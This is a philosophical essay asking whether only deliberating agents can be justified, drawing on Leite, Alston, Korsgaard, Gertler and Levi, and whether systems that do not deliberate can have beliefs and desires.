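# Does Normative Evaluation Require a Deliberating Agent? Justification, Belief and Desire in Systems That Do Not Deliberate

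## The argument and the distinctions it depends on

Normative evaluation means judging something against a standard of how it ought to be, rather than describing it or predicting what it will do. People evaluate beliefs, choices and machines in this way, but philosophers disagree about what a thing must be like for such a judgement to make sense. Some accept the deliberation requirement, the thesis that only an agent that can deliberate and defend itself with reasons is ever justified or unjustified in anything. If this thesis is true, and beliefs and desires are by nature open to being assessed as justified or unjustified, then a system that does not deliberate has no beliefs or desires in the full sense, however well an observer can predict its behaviour by supposing that it has them.

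The argument draws on the philosophy of mind, action and knowledge. Its parts come from different authors, most of whom accept only some of it, so it helps to look at a few cases before setting out the argument.

### A thermostat, a dog and a doctor

A thermostat set to 19 degrees switches on the heating when the room falls to 18. A dog digs under an oak where it saw someone bury a bone the day before. A doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient with a fever because a laboratory report shows a bacterial infection.

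The thermostat is right if the room is cold, the dog is right if the bone is still under the oak, and the doctor is right if the patient needs the drug. Being right in this sense means that the response matches the world, which can happen by luck.

When we say that something worked properly, we are comparing it with what it is for. A thermostat whose sensor has stuck at 18 degrees does not work properly, even when the room happens to be at 18 and the heating comes on as it should. The dog's eyesight and memory can work properly even if the dog digs and finds nothing because somebody moved the bone overnight. The same is true of the doctor's eyesight and memory, though it would be odd to say that the doctor worked properly.

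The word "justified" works differently. The doctor was justified if the report gave her good enough reason to prescribe, even if the laboratory had swapped two samples and the drug did nothing. If she had prescribed the drug because the manufacturer paid for her holiday, she would have been unjustified, even if it cured the patient. Someone who hears that the thermostat was justified will look for a person the word could apply to, presumably whoever chose 19 degrees. The dog is the hard case because it had, in one sense, excellent evidence about the bone, but it cannot cite that evidence or defend its choice of tree. Philosophers who accept the deliberation requirement think this inability rules out calling the dog justified, while their opponents think it is irrelevant.

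A faulty thermostat is to blame for a cold house only in the sense that it caused the cold, as a blocked pipe might. Blaming the doctor takes more than that. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* states that, in general, accountability requires an action to stand in the right relation to the agent as well as to a norm. Philosophers have variously looked for that relation in the agent's intentional states, in a process that responds to reasons, and in her normative commitments. The doctor is also answerable, meaning that it is fitting to demand that she give her reasons and change course if they are bad. In *On Justifying and Being Justified*, the epistemologist Adam Leite (2004) observes that someone who shouts at a dog for barking at nothing does not think the dog rationally obliged to give up its belief.

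### Reasons that favour, motivate and explain

The argument is easy to misread without separating three senses of "reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes a normative reason, which counts in favour of an action, from a motivating reason, which is the consideration in light of which someone acts, and an explanatory reason, which explains why the person acted. The three differ in the case of Shakespeare's Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so her infidelity cannot be a normative reason for killing her. Othello's motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is the fact that he believes in it.

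Like Othello, the doctor with the swapped sample acts on a false belief. Her motivating reason is the infection she supposes the patient to have, and her belief in it explains the prescription, but there is no infection to count in favour of the drug. Many philosophers add that she has a subjective reason, something she believes that makes prescribing reasonable, but no objective one. She can therefore be justified in prescribing the drug even though it is the wrong one.

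A person can also have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. The 2009 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* describes Lancelot campaigning to save the rainforest only because he hopes to impress Guinevere. Saving the rainforest may well be worthwhile, but that is not why he campaigns. The same is true of beliefs. As Leite points out, a person can have all the evidence she needs for a belief and still hold it out of wishful thinking. In that case, the evidence is not her reason for holding the belief. Epistemologists call the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation.

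Only explanation applies to the thermostat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mention a very broad use of "explanatory reason" that covers anything that features in the explanation of anything. In that sense the falling temperature is the reason the heating came on, just as rust may be the reason a bridge collapsed, even if the thermostat did not take the cold as favouring heat. What the dog saw yesterday explains its digging. It is much less clear whether the dog treats what it saw as favouring the oak over the rose bed, or whether the memory simply causes it to dig there. Many philosophers hold that anyone who acts for a reason must take that reason to favour the act, and critics commonly offer animals and small children as counterexamples.

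To believe something is to take it to be true, and to desire something is to want it to be so. Mark Platts, in a passage quoted in Forcehimes's *A theory of assessability for reasonableness* (2025), explains the difference in terms of fit. A belief that does not fit the world is at fault and should be given up, whereas a desire that the world does not yet fit is not at fault, and the remedy, if there is one, is to change the world.

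An agent is something that acts rather than merely moves. On Donald Davidson's influential 1963 account, an intentional action is a bodily movement that a belief and a desire together cause in the right way. For example, a doctor gives a patient a drug because she wants the patient well and believes the drug will help. If this account is right, and a system that does not deliberate has no beliefs or desires, as the argument concludes, then such a system does not act intentionally either.

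### Being justified and justifying

Being justified is a state, whereas justifying is an activity in which a person states what she takes to be good reasons, commits herself to them and tries to answer objections. The doctor may be justified at noon but not justify the prescription until three, when a colleague questions it, or she may never justify it.

William Alston thought it a plain confusion to equate being justified in a belief with justifying it. On his view, a belief may be justified even if its holder is incapable of justifying it. Robert Audi compares this to the way a little child can have a good character without being able to defend it against attack. Leite, who quotes both of them, disagrees and holds that for mature human beings, being justified ordinarily consists in being able to justify.

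An intermediate position starts from Alston's own suggestion that the concept of a justified belief took hold because people challenge one another's beliefs and respond to the challenges. Declan Smithies builds on this in *Why Justification Matters*. He proposes that a belief is justified if and only if it would survive ideal critical reflection on its actual basis, that is, reflection by someone who assesses the grounds as well as they can be assessed. The believer need not be capable of such reflection, since an idealised counterpart could do it instead. Unlike Leite's account, this proposal leaves open whether the dog's belief is justified, even though the dog cannot reflect. The answer depends on how well its grounds for picking the oak would hold up if a competent reflector examined them.

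### Two senses of deliberation

Deliberating, in a thin sense, is comparing several options before acting. Oliver Sourbut's *Deliberation Everywhere* breaks this into generating candidate proposals, promoting or demoting them by some criterion, and turning the result into activity. A system that produces a single response, with no alternatives to compare, is reactive, as a thermostat or a Venus flytrap is.

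Surprisingly many systems count as thin deliberators. A climbing plant sends out shoots, tests them for support and light, and grows along the ones that do well. In a foraging ant colony, the routes of individual workers serve as proposals and scent trails promote them, though no single ant need compare anything. A chess program that generates possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the best one is as clear a case as any. Sourbut calls his analysis tentative and concedes that assigning an algorithm to a system always involves some arbitrary choices of description.

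He also shows that a reactive system can perform very well. One step of gradient descent, the procedure commonly used to train neural networks, computes one direction of improvement and moves that way without weighing others. Repeated many times, it can use a fraction of the resources to match the results of natural selection, which does try out alternatives. So success is poor evidence of deliberation, even in the thin sense.

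Deliberation in the full sense means asking what there is reason to do or believe, settling the matter on that basis, and being able to answer for the result. *Practical deliberation is normative* distinguishes it from prediction and instrumental reasoning, which resemble it. A doctor who wonders what to prescribe is not forecasting her own behaviour. If she consulted her past habits to find out what she would do, she would be treating the choice as if it were not up to her. Instrumental reasoning starts from an intention to reach some end and looks for means. The chess program only looks for means to win, and does not consider whether to let a discouraged child win instead.

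The dog probably falls somewhere between the chess program and the doctor. Darwin wrote that animals "may constantly be seen to pause, deliberate, and resolve". Tyler Burge, whom Forcehimes quotes alongside Darwin, grants that animals and small children reason, but says they reason blind, without appreciating reasons as reasons. He calls reasoning that involves this appreciation "critical reasoning". A dog that sniffs at two patches of earth and picks one has compared options and may have drawn an inference, but as far as anyone can tell, it has not considered whether a smell is good evidence of a bone.

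The argument below uses "deliberation" in the full sense. If it used the thin sense, it would still rule out the thermostat, but it would give no reason to deny beliefs to a chess program or to ivy.

### The argument in six steps

A non-deliberating system responds to its situation, perhaps very successfully, without considering reasons for and against. The argument that such a system has no real beliefs or desires is as follows.

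1. To evaluate something normatively is to ask whether it is justified.
2. Only what its holder can defend with reasons is justified or unjustified.
3. Only deliberating agents can defend anything with reasons.
4. So only deliberating agents, and what they believe, want and do, are open to normative evaluation.
5. Beliefs and desires are by nature open to normative evaluation.
6. So non-deliberating systems have no beliefs or desires, except in a manner of speaking.

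Steps 1 to 3 yield step 4, and steps 4 and 5 yield step 6, provided that "normative evaluation" means the same thing throughout. It is not obvious that it can. Step 5 is most plausible if evaluation includes simple correctness, since a belief can be true or false. But step 1 is then false, because one can say that the dog digging in the wrong place has got something wrong without asking whether it was justified. If evaluation means only assessing justification, step 1 is true by definition, but step 5 becomes the much stronger claim that nothing counts as a belief unless one can ask whether its holder is justified. Given step 2, this claim rules out any believer who could not offer a defence, and it needs a separate argument.

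How bold it is depends on what makes belief a normative notion. *Mind and value* considers two possibilities. Calling someone a believer may imply an "ought", for instance that a person who believes something ought to believe what follows from it. Or perhaps nobody grasps the concept of belief without assenting to some such claims. The second possibility does little to support step 5, because only someone who uses the concept would have to understand what believers ought to think, and that is the dog's owner rather than the dog.

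Desires pose a greater problem for the argument. T. M. Scanlon calls attitudes "judgement-sensitive" if one can sensibly ask for reasons for them. The doctor's wish to see her patient recover is plainly such an attitude, but thirst fits the description poorly. Derek Parfit, as Forcehimes reports, held that even liking or disliking a sensation is neither reasonable nor unreasonable, and he had human beings in mind. If some human wants are like this, step 5 is false as it stands. A defender could restrict it to desires that rest on a judgement about what is worth having, but step 6 would then cover only those desires too, and it would not rule out the dog's desire for its bone.

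The main positions divide over the steps like this:

- Leite accepts steps 2 and 3, and step 4 for the kind of evaluation that carries obligations, but he still speaks of a dog's beliefs and so does not draw step 6.
- Forcehimes accepts something close to steps 2 to 4, with actual critical reasoning in place of the ability to defend, and rejects step 5, since he grants simple animals attitudes that he calls "areasonable".
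- Isaac Levi (2012), in *Rationality and commitment*, treats rationality as a standard for agents who deliberate, and he accepts steps 5 and 6 if Hinzen, in *The mind we do not change*, is right that he equates the mental with the prescriptive.
- Robert Brandom, who ties belief to the exchange of reasons, accepts steps 5 and 6 but denies step 2, since he thinks one can be justified without being able to justify.
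- Alston and Audi deny step 2 outright.
- Smithies also denies step 2, though he keeps a link between justification and reflection.
- Ruth Millikan and others who derive standards from biological function deny step 1, because a heart can malfunction without being unjustified.
- Daniel Dennett denies step 6: for him a system has beliefs if one can reliably predict it by treating it as a rational agent, a strategy he calls the intentional stance.

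## Being justified as being able to justify

Step 2 of the argument restricts justification to what its holder can defend with reasons. Everyday reactions seem to support this. If a man insists on a surprising claim, gives reasons that plainly fail to support it and has no reply when a listener points this out, most people would tell him to find better reasons or drop the claim. Leite takes this reaction at face value. He thinks most recent epistemologists have explained it away and so lost sight of why people are open to such criticism.

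The following case expands on one of his. Anna believes that a man charged with burglary is innocent. A witness with a criminal record has told her that the suspect was with him on the night of the burglary. Anna also grew up next door to the suspect and has always been fond of him. A colleague asks what she bases her belief on, and whether she is willing to rest it on the word of a convicted felon. She may stand by the witness's word, or she may decide that it isn't good enough. Was she justified before the colleague spoke, and does her answer change anything?

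### Justifying as a report

On William Alston's account, as Leite sets it out, a belief is justified if it rests on an adequate ground. The ground is whatever experience, memory or other mental state served as input when the belief formed. It is adequate if, given how the world usually is, it is a highly reliable sign that the belief is true. So Anna was justified before the colleague spoke if the witness's testimony led her to her belief and testimony of that kind is highly reliable, but not if her fondness led her to it. Her reply is at best an accurate report of these facts. Thinking about the question might change what sustains her belief from then on, but saying "I believe it because of the witness" does not in itself make her belief more or less justified.

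In his early work, Laurence BonJour judged justification by whether a person's beliefs as a whole were consistent and supported one another. On this view, whether Anna is justified in believing the suspect innocent depends on whether that belief follows acceptably from her other beliefs. She need not have spelled out the inference, and BonJour allowed that a person might be too stupid to do so.

Leite calls the picture behind these theories, which Audi shares, the "Spectatorial Conception". On this view, facts about Anna settle whether she is justified before she says anything. Justifying is an optional attempt to find out those facts and report them, much as she might find out and report her blood group.

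This dispute is different from the better-known one between accessibility internalists, who hold that a person must be able to find out by reflection what justifies her, and externalists, who do not. Both sides can accept the Spectatorial Conception. Even someone who held that Anna must be able to state every fact that justifies her could still think of her as a spectator with a good view. Leite is an externalist in another respect, because he thinks that whether a reason is good depends on how the world is, whatever Anna or her colleagues think of it.

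### Why the report needs a basing relation

A theory of this kind needs more than a list of Anna's evidence, because she could have excellent evidence and still believe out of fondness. The theorist therefore needs the basing relation, and has to say that it holds whatever Anna later says in her defence. Leite finds an especially clear version of this view in a 1970 paper by Gilbert Harman. For Harman, Anna's reasons are the considerations that figure in the correct psychological explanation of her belief. Much of her reasoning is unconscious, so she often cannot say what her reasons are. When she wonders whether the witness's word is one of them, she is wondering whether it influenced her.

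When someone challenges a belief, people rarely examine their own psychology to find their reason for it. Anna would probably think about the witness, and consider whether he had anything to gain and whether he knew details that he could only have known by being there. Suppose she replied, "To the best of my knowledge, my reason is what the witness told me. Yes, I'm fairly sure it is." Her colleague would tell her to make up her mind, not to investigate herself further. Leite allows an exception for someone who once worked through an explicit chain of inference and is now trying to remember it.

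Leite concedes that an opponent might explain these habits away, so he turns to the purpose of the basing relation, which is to tie a person's standing to the quality of particular reasons. When Anna sincerely declares that she believes the suspect innocent because of what the witness said, her declaration ordinarily makes the testimony her reason. It also obliges her to find a better reason or drop the belief if the witness turns out to be lying. Leite compares this with declaring an intention. Someone who seriously says that she intends to resign thereby intends to resign, unless she is irrational or changes her mind. It does not follow that she can intend things at will. Leite could not seriously declare an intention to jump out of his third-floor window, and likewise Anna cannot base her belief on something she considers worthless.

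If her declaration were only a hypothesis about her own mind, she could defend herself on learning that the witness spent that night in a police cell. She could say that her belief may have been based on something else all along, and that she might therefore be justified after all, but nobody would accept this defence.

Leite also thinks the Spectatorial Conception leads to incoherence. Suppose a psychologist convinces Anna that the witness's word sustains her belief, and Anna judges his word worthless. On that conception, she should be able to say, "My belief is based on his word, but I don't base it on his word." The charge is less damaging than it looks, because Leite admits in a note that a person can intelligibly say "that is my reason, but it's a rotten one", which he classes as irrational, not incoherent. A causal theorist could say that "is based on" describes what sustains Anna's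 belief, that "I base it on" describes what she endorses, and that the two go together in a rational person.

Much therefore depends on whether a merely causal link could make it fair to evaluate Anna. Leite thinks it could not, because if her deliberation never directly settles what her beliefs rest on, judging her by what they rest on is no fairer than judging her by her heart rate. Reliable causal control would not help. A skilled hypnotist may control his victims' beliefs and be responsible for causing them, but the beliefs are still theirs. Or suppose that human minds were deranged in a regular way, so that whenever people settled on one reason for a belief, a quite different belief came to sustain it. They could predict and control what sustained their beliefs, but it would be perverse to judge them by it. These examples show that causal control is not enough to make a reason someone's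 own, but they do not show that only direct settlement by deliberation would be enough.

### Taking a stand

In Leite's own account, Anna believes the suspect innocent on the basis of the witness's word if two conditions hold. First, she believes what the witness said, endorses it as an adequate reason, and is committed to responding suitably if it proves inadequate. A commitment, in this sense, is something a person's attitudes bind her to, whether or not she lives up to it. Second, her endorsement and commitment help to explain, in ordinary psychological terms, what she believes and does.

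Endorsement matters because a person can hardly be offering something as a reason for her belief if she doesn't think it supports that belief. In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, Leite imagines a man who says that his lawn has moles because it is full of holes and collapsed tunnels. Asked whether these are good evidence of moles, he says he has no idea. It is hard to imagine a competent adult saying this seriously. Leite quotes Judith Thomson's related point that a man who says "p, so q" without believing that p is a reason for q is at best guessing.

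The requirement that the commitment explain something rules out rationalisation. If fondness alone sustains Anna's belief, her sincere appeal to the witness does not make his word her reason. This is a large concession, because what she says under challenge then does not always settle what her reason is. Leite treats rationalisation as a special case in which a person has lost some of her rational authority over her own mind, but how special it is depends on how often people misreport their reasons.

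A person can have a reason without deliberating. Two people are crossing a snowy meadow, and one remarks that someone has been there recently. Her companion sees footprints ahead and takes these to be her reason. On Leite's account he is right, because she has the general ability to make things her reasons and would cite the footprints if he asked. By contrast, psychologists use sophisticated representations of motion to explain how someone sees where a ball will land. These representations may explain the person's belief, but it would be ludicrous to say that she has committed herself to them.

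Leite thinks some beliefs have no basis at all. He believes that he lives in the United States, and countless experiences explain why, but there is no particular reason for which he believes it. He also believes that his wife loves him and that she would not lie to him about their relationship. Either belief could support the other, and nothing about him settles which is based on the other. He holds that such beliefs can still be justified.

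Leite acknowledges that rejecting the Spectatorial Conception does not by itself establish that being justified requires being able to justify. Someone could agree that people sometimes determine what their reasons are by committing to them, and still hold that good reasons can justify the belief of a person who is unable to produce them. Leite asks us to imagine a man whose belief has a good causal history, but who can only ever think of bad reasons when he tries to defend it. Nothing explains this failure, not even forgetfulness or anxiety. Leite concludes that the good reasons affected the man but that he never believed anything because of them. This is plausible for beliefs that people hold for particular reasons. His argument is weaker for beliefs like the one about living in the United States. He says that we expect adults to be able to say something in defence of these too, and that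 he sees no good motive for exempting them, but other philosophers do exempt some of them.

He holds that for normal adults, being justified is the same as being able to justify, which means being able to base a belief on objectively good reasons and to answer certain objections. He says successfully justifying a belief is more like achieving checkmate than announcing that one has won.

A person can be able to justify a belief even if she is inarticulate or temporarily unable to defend it. Exhaustion or panic does not remove this ability, just as a sore toe does not remove a sprinter's ability to run fast. An inarticulate mechanic can defend his view that the fuel pump is at fault by tapping on something with a screwdriver and saying "Listen to that". In many settings, "I can see that it is so" is defence enough. But the person must already have what she needs to justify the belief. Andrew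 Wiles did not have a justification for Fermat's Last Theorem before he worked out his proof merely because he would one day find it. Being able to justify a belief is also different from being able to persuade others, since a stubborn or dense audience may reject a good justification and an ignorant but eloquent speaker may persuade people without one.

Anna was therefore justified before the colleague's question if she could have defended her belief with what she already knew, and if fondness was not what sustained it. There may have been no fact yet about whether she based it on the witness's word. Once she defends the belief by citing his word, his word becomes her reason. If it is good evidence and she can meet the objections to it, she is justified, and she was justified earlier because she already had this defence available. If she decides that his word isn't good enough and has nothing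 else to offer, she was not justified earlier either, and she ought to give up the belief, because keeping it would be dogmatic. Alston might say instead that she had given up a justified belief, if the witness's word was in fact a reliable ground and she had misjudged it.

Leite's standard may be stricter than ordinary usage in one way. He holds that the objections a person must be able to defeat depend partly on what is actually true. The doctor whose laboratory swapped two samples could not defeat the objection that they had been swapped. On a strict reading, she was therefore unjustified in believing that her patient had an infection, though many people would call her justified but unlucky.

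Leite thinks the account also explains why people are fit subjects of this kind of evaluation. We can demand that Anna give up her belief or find a better reason because she can make things her reasons by committing herself to them. In the paper on moles, Leite says that the capacity to change one's beliefs through deliberation is sufficient for praise and blame, even though nobody can believe at will. Step 2 also needs the capacity to be necessary. Leite claims this in the 2004 paper, where he says that a creature that cannot hold beliefs for reasons is not open to evaluation in the way adult humans are. He does not deny that psychology or neuroscience might explain the capacity, but Anna would not answer her colleague by reciting the neurological facts that enable her to answer him.

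### Acting on a desire

Leite expects the same pattern to hold for actions. A diner leaves the table and tells her companion that he may eat her chocolate terrine. He does not hear her over the noise of the restaurant, but he eats it anyway. He was entitled to the dessert, but he is open to criticism because he had no idea that he was.

Christine Korsgaard's *The Activity of Reason* (2009) gives a single account of reasons for belief and reasons for action, on which a reason is a ground that the person has endorsed. By a ground she means, in the simplest case, a representation that causes a creature to do what it does. She thinks that a nonhuman animal perceives things as already calling for a response, for example as food to be eaten or a predator to be avoided, so it has no need to ask whether it should respond that way. Human beings are also aware of how their perceptions and desires incline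 them to believe or act. Someone who notices that his desire for another glass of wine is inclining him to pour one can ask whether to do so. Korsgaard calls this separation from the desire "reflective distance". She argues that to settle the question he must either endorse the desire as a ground for pouring the wine or reject it. If he endorses the desire, it becomes a reason for his action and not merely a cause.

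Some of her opponents think that a belief and a desire supply the reason for an action simply by causing it in the right way. She argued against them in a 1997 essay, using an example from Thomas Nagel that *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle* (2015) also discusses. A man has been conditioned so that whenever he wants a drink and believes that the object in front of him is a pencil sharpener, he puts a coin in it. His belief and desire together cause his action, but he is plainly not acting rationally.

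If the man put his coin in a drinks machine instead of a pencil sharpener, wanting a drink and believing that the machine sells drinks, he would be doing the correct thing. But on Korsgaard's view he would be no more rational than before if conditioning still explained his behaviour in the same way. He has to see for himself that the belief and the desire together give him a reason, and this recognition has to move him. *Acting for a Reason and Following a Principle* calls this the guidance condition and rejects it, arguing that it leads to a regress.

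Apart from any regress, the example may be persuasive partly because of a feature that Korsgaard does not need. We naturally imagine that the conditioned man is rigid and would keep putting coins into a machine with an "out of order" sign on it. The dog that digs under the oak is more flexible. It will probably stop if it smells the bone elsewhere, even if it never considers whether a smell is evidence. The man's case shows that a belief and a desire can cause behaviour without giving the agent a reason for it, but what the man lacks might be flexibility rather than recognition.

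Korsgaard's claim is bolder than Leite's in one respect. For Leite, Anna's commitment settles which reason she has for her belief but does not make that reason a good one. Korsgaard thinks that there are reasons at all only because self-conscious creatures need them. Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and Joseph Raz hold instead that certain facts simply count in favour of certain acts, and that the task of reason is to recognise them. Korsgaard objects that it would then be luck that the world contained just the reasons that deliberators require. She does not think that endorsing something always makes it a good reason, because a person can reflect badly. For her, an objective reason is one that someone would reach by carrying the reflection through correctly. Parfit and his allies could grant that endorsement gives the wine drinker a motivating reason but deny that it gives him a normative one.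 Step 2 does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it concerns when a person is justified, not where normative reasons come from.

Critics have also objected that Korsgaard depicts a person as "backing up" from her desires, as if they lay outside practical reason, and that such desires could have no bearing on what she ought to do. Pendlebury replies in *The Kantian's Desire* that reason can give a desire its bearing on deliberation even if the desire came from somewhere else. Nagel observes in *Universality and the Reflective Self* that we do not face a choice about everything we notice in ourselves. We face one about our beliefs, acts and intentions, but not about whether to be mortal. Thirst seems to be like mortality in this respect, since a thirsty person can decide whether to drink but not whether to be thirsty. Korsgaard's account thus supports requiring endorsement for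 acting on a desire, but does not assess the desire itself. She also ascribes desires freely to other animals, so she offers no support for step 6.

### A child who cannot defend what it believes

The most natural objection to Leite's view is Audi's comparison with a child's good character. A small child who sees the cat on the sofa surely has a justified belief that the cat is there, even if the child could not defend it. But Audi's remark, taken literally, is about a believer who cannot show that she has a justified belief. Leite asks instead for reasons for the belief itself, and he denies that giving them requires justified beliefs about one's own justification. A five-year-old who says that the cat is on the sofa "because I can see her", and who takes it back when she finds that it was a cushion, may well pass his test.

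A toddler would not pass this test. At eighteen months, Leite's son believed that aeroplanes flying overhead were geese. Leite thinks that neither "justified" nor "unjustified" applied to this belief, just as people do not call a toddler immoral for biting. The boy, like the barking dog, was under no obligation to give up his belief. Even when such a child gets something right, he is not yet in a position to vouch for it and invite others to take his word.

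Leite grants that a toddler or a dog may be sensitive to good evidence, and he doesn't mind people calling the resulting belief "justified", as long as they don't assume it has the same status as an adult's. Elsewhere he says that different abilities allow for different statuses. This answers Audi, but it weakens the argument about non-deliberating systems. If there are two kinds of justification, step 2 is true of only one of them. How well a dog's evidence supports its belief is a normative question, even though the dog could not be obliged to answer it.

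An opponent could still say that the adult has the toddler's kind of justification plus an ability to talk about it. Leite rejects this. He says that if we start from the animal case and add reflection, we will again picture an adult's reasons as processes going on inside her, and lose the commitments that make it fair to hold her to them. He treats talk of an animal's reasons as an extension of the adult case. But a child's belief about the cat is very unlikely to change from one sort of status to another on a single day. Leite himself notes that adults impose something like these demands on children from a very early age, and that this is part of how children become able to meet them. The boundary that step 2 requires is therefore likely to extend over a long period of childhood.

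### Diane takes up meditation

In *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, Brie Gertler argues against the idea that a belief is fully a person's own only if her reasons shape it directly. She criticizes Korsgaard, Burge, Richard Moran and others for holding it. She does not discuss Leite, but his remarks about heart rates and hypnotists rely on a similar idea.

Her example is Diane, who finds the arguments against free will compelling and concludes that nobody is morally responsible for anything. One day Diane sees an oil company executive leave his parked SUV, scratches it with her keys, and thinks he had it coming. Later she realises that her attitudes still conflict with her conclusion. More argument would not help, since she is already convinced. She has good evidence that mindfulness meditation weakens such feelings, so she takes it up, and after long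 practice she no longer blames anyone.

Meditating is not a way of weighing reasons. Moran holds that when deliberation goes as it should, a person who reaches a conclusion needs to do nothing more to believe it. If she has to work on herself, she has lost authority over her mind and can only control it as she might control something outside her. Gertler sees no reason to think less of Diane for needing to do this work. Diane's evidence both explains why she has her belief and supports it. She made the effort because she cares about believing what the evidence favours, and she would change her mind again if she met a better argument. She is responsible for what she now believes according to the leading theories of responsibility, which appeal to a person's values, her responsiveness to reasons, or whether admiration and resentment are fitting.

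Gertler also answers the hypnotist example. Diane's assessment of the evidence both explains and supports her belief. If she brainwashed a friend into the same view, the friend's own assessment would do neither for the friend's belief. Diane's belief is her own because her reasons led to it, even if indirectly. This seems right, and it shows that Leite's examples of control without ownership prove less than he might want.

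Leite's account of justification survives, however. By the end, Diane can defend her belief by setting out the arguments that persuaded her. When she scratched the car, she could not defend the thought that the executive deserved it. If that thought was a belief, which Gertler leaves open, it was unjustified on Leite's account. He also says that a state is not attributable to a person if deliberation never directly determines states of that kind. Deliberation does directly determine some beliefs, so his claim does not require it to directly produce every belief a person is answerable for.

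Gertler grants, for the sake of argument, that indirect methods depend on direct ones. Nobody could set out to bring a belief into line with her reasons unless those reasons had already shaped some judgement directly, such as Diane's judgement that the arguments count against moral responsibility. Diane is responsible for how meditation changed her because she used it to carry out a conclusion she had reached by thinking. A sedative might cure a dog of its hostility to postmen, but the dog would not have concluded beforehand that postmen are harmless.

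## Rationality as a standard for those who decide

Diane accepted the arguments against moral responsibility long before she stopped blaming people. Isaac Levi, a pragmatist philosopher at Columbia University, would say that she changed her mind when she accepted them, because she was then bound to give up the thought that the executive had it coming. Throughout *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), Levi distinguishes a person's commitments, which are what her attitudes bind her to, from her performance, which is what she thinks, says and does. Leite holds that an adult's reasons for her beliefs depend on her commitments, and Levi goes further by treating the beliefs and desires themselves as commitments.

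### A standard that nobody meets

Levi's principles of rationality require only that a person's beliefs, values and choices cohere. They do not specify what she should value or which theories she should accept. Even so, Levi thinks no person or institution satisfies them, and he compares beliefs and values to religious vows that only an angel could keep. Anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic is committed to every theorem that follows from them, but nobody has the memory or computing power to work out all those theorems. Emotional turmoil and self-deception cause further failures.

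Levi argues against lowering the standard to something people can manage, and Hinzen quotes and endorses his argument. However far we trim the principles, Levi says, some situations will still be too complex or stressful for people to satisfy them, so we would go on trimming until nothing of interest was left. This argument works against anyone who wants a standard that people can always meet, but it is less effective against the modest proposal that a person is obliged to draw only the conclusions one could reasonably expect her to draw. Levi himself goes some way towards that proposal, since he does not think that anyone must obey the principles to the letter. He holds instead that someone who falls short has an obligation to take steps to do better.

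People violate the principles of rationality so often that the principles make poor laws of behaviour. Levi's chapter *Rationality, prediction, and autonomous choice* (2012 online edition) distinguishes several uses for them: explaining and predicting what people do, setting standards of rational health, designing rational automata, and guiding a perplexed person who has to make a decision. He argues that principles a person uses to criticise herself cannot also be laws of prediction or blueprints for automata. Dennett's intentional stance assumes rationality in order to predict behaviour, which is the use Levi rejects. Human failings alone do not establish Levi's claim, since an inaccurate theory may still predict well enough to be useful. He has a separate argument for it, which concerns what a person can predict about her own choices.

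### What Jones believes about Bill

Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, describes a man, Jones, who fully believes that Bill is Joe's father. For Levi, this means Jones is certain of it and does not treat its falsehood as a serious possibility. Jones would say yes if asked whether Bill was Joe's father, and he would include Joe in a party for Bill's children. Once Jones learns that Joe is married to Sue, he is committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he has not put the two facts together. Putting them together improves his performance but does not change his commitments.

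"Jones believes that Bill is Joe's father" can mean that Jones is committed to believing it, that he has at least some of the dispositions that would fulfil this commitment, or that he is displaying one of them, for instance by saying so. Levi's theory of rational belief change is about commitments. He compares it to classical thermodynamics, which relates one state of equilibrium to another without describing the path between them. Jones would be in equilibrium if he had drawn every conclusion he was committed to, but nobody is ever in that state.

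The distinction is also meant to explain how people can be accountable for what they believe. If coming to believe something is only a response to stimulation, as W. V. Quine held, people seem to lack the control that would make it sensible to ask them for a justification. Levi replies that people control what they commit themselves to, much as they control what they promise. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, doubts that this removes the problem. Committing oneself to a belief would be pointless unless it made one more likely to have the belief, and a follower of Quine would deny that it does. Diane's case gives Levi some support, because her conclusion eventually changed her attitudes, though it took months of meditation. Psychologists would have to establish how often commitments have such effects.

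### Inquiry and therapy

Levi would class Diane's meditation as therapy, which is for people who fail to live up to their commitments or do not realise what they are committed to. Hinzen includes training and prosthetic devices among its forms. A sketch of Joe's family tree might be all the therapy Jones needs. A person inquires, by contrast, when she needs to justify changing her commitments. Diane did this when she weighed the arguments about free will, and she had finished before she took up meditation.

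Levi follows Charles Sanders Peirce in holding that a person does not have to justify to herself what she already fully believes. She has no real doubt about it, and the mere logical possibility of error does not make her doubt it. She does need to justify changing her mind. One of Levi's examples, which Olsson retells, is the invasion of Iraq. George W. Bush and his colleagues were presumably certain before the invasion that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. On Peirce's view, they did not have to justify this belief to themselves, though they arguably had to justify it to the public and the United Nations. They later changed their minds, and one can also ask whether that change was justified.

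Levi thus disagrees with Leite about step 2 of the argument, which limits justification to what its holder can defend with reasons. Leite asks whether Anna can defend her belief that the suspect is innocent, whereas Levi asks whether she was right to add it to her beliefs, or would now be right to drop it, given what she wants from her inquiry. For Levi, she does not need to defend the belief to herself if she is already certain of it and nothing has disturbed that certainty.

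That seems too lenient if fondness made her certain. Levi could say that she was not justified in becoming certain that way. But he also says that epistemologists should care about improving knowledge, not about its pedigree, and the problem with Anna's belief is its pedigree. Olsson, who is otherwise sympathetic to Levi, thinks pedigree matters once we consider the social side of knowledge. Anna's colleague, who has to decide whether to rely on her, would presumably agree.

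### Signing a contract

Levi thinks that a commitment cannot, even in principle, be a state of the brain or a pattern of behaviour, including one that psychologists have yet to identify. In an example that Hinzen retells from *The Covenant of Reason*, people draw up a contract. One can describe in physical terms how a pen moves across paper, but one cannot tell from that description what anybody owes. Describing the same event as taking on an obligation requires moral principles and the law of contract. Likewise, handing over money later counts as a payment only in light of the agreement.

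Levi thinks the same is true of beliefs and desires. To say that Jones believes something is to say what he is committed to thinking and doing, and we can't infer such commitments from any physical description, however detailed.

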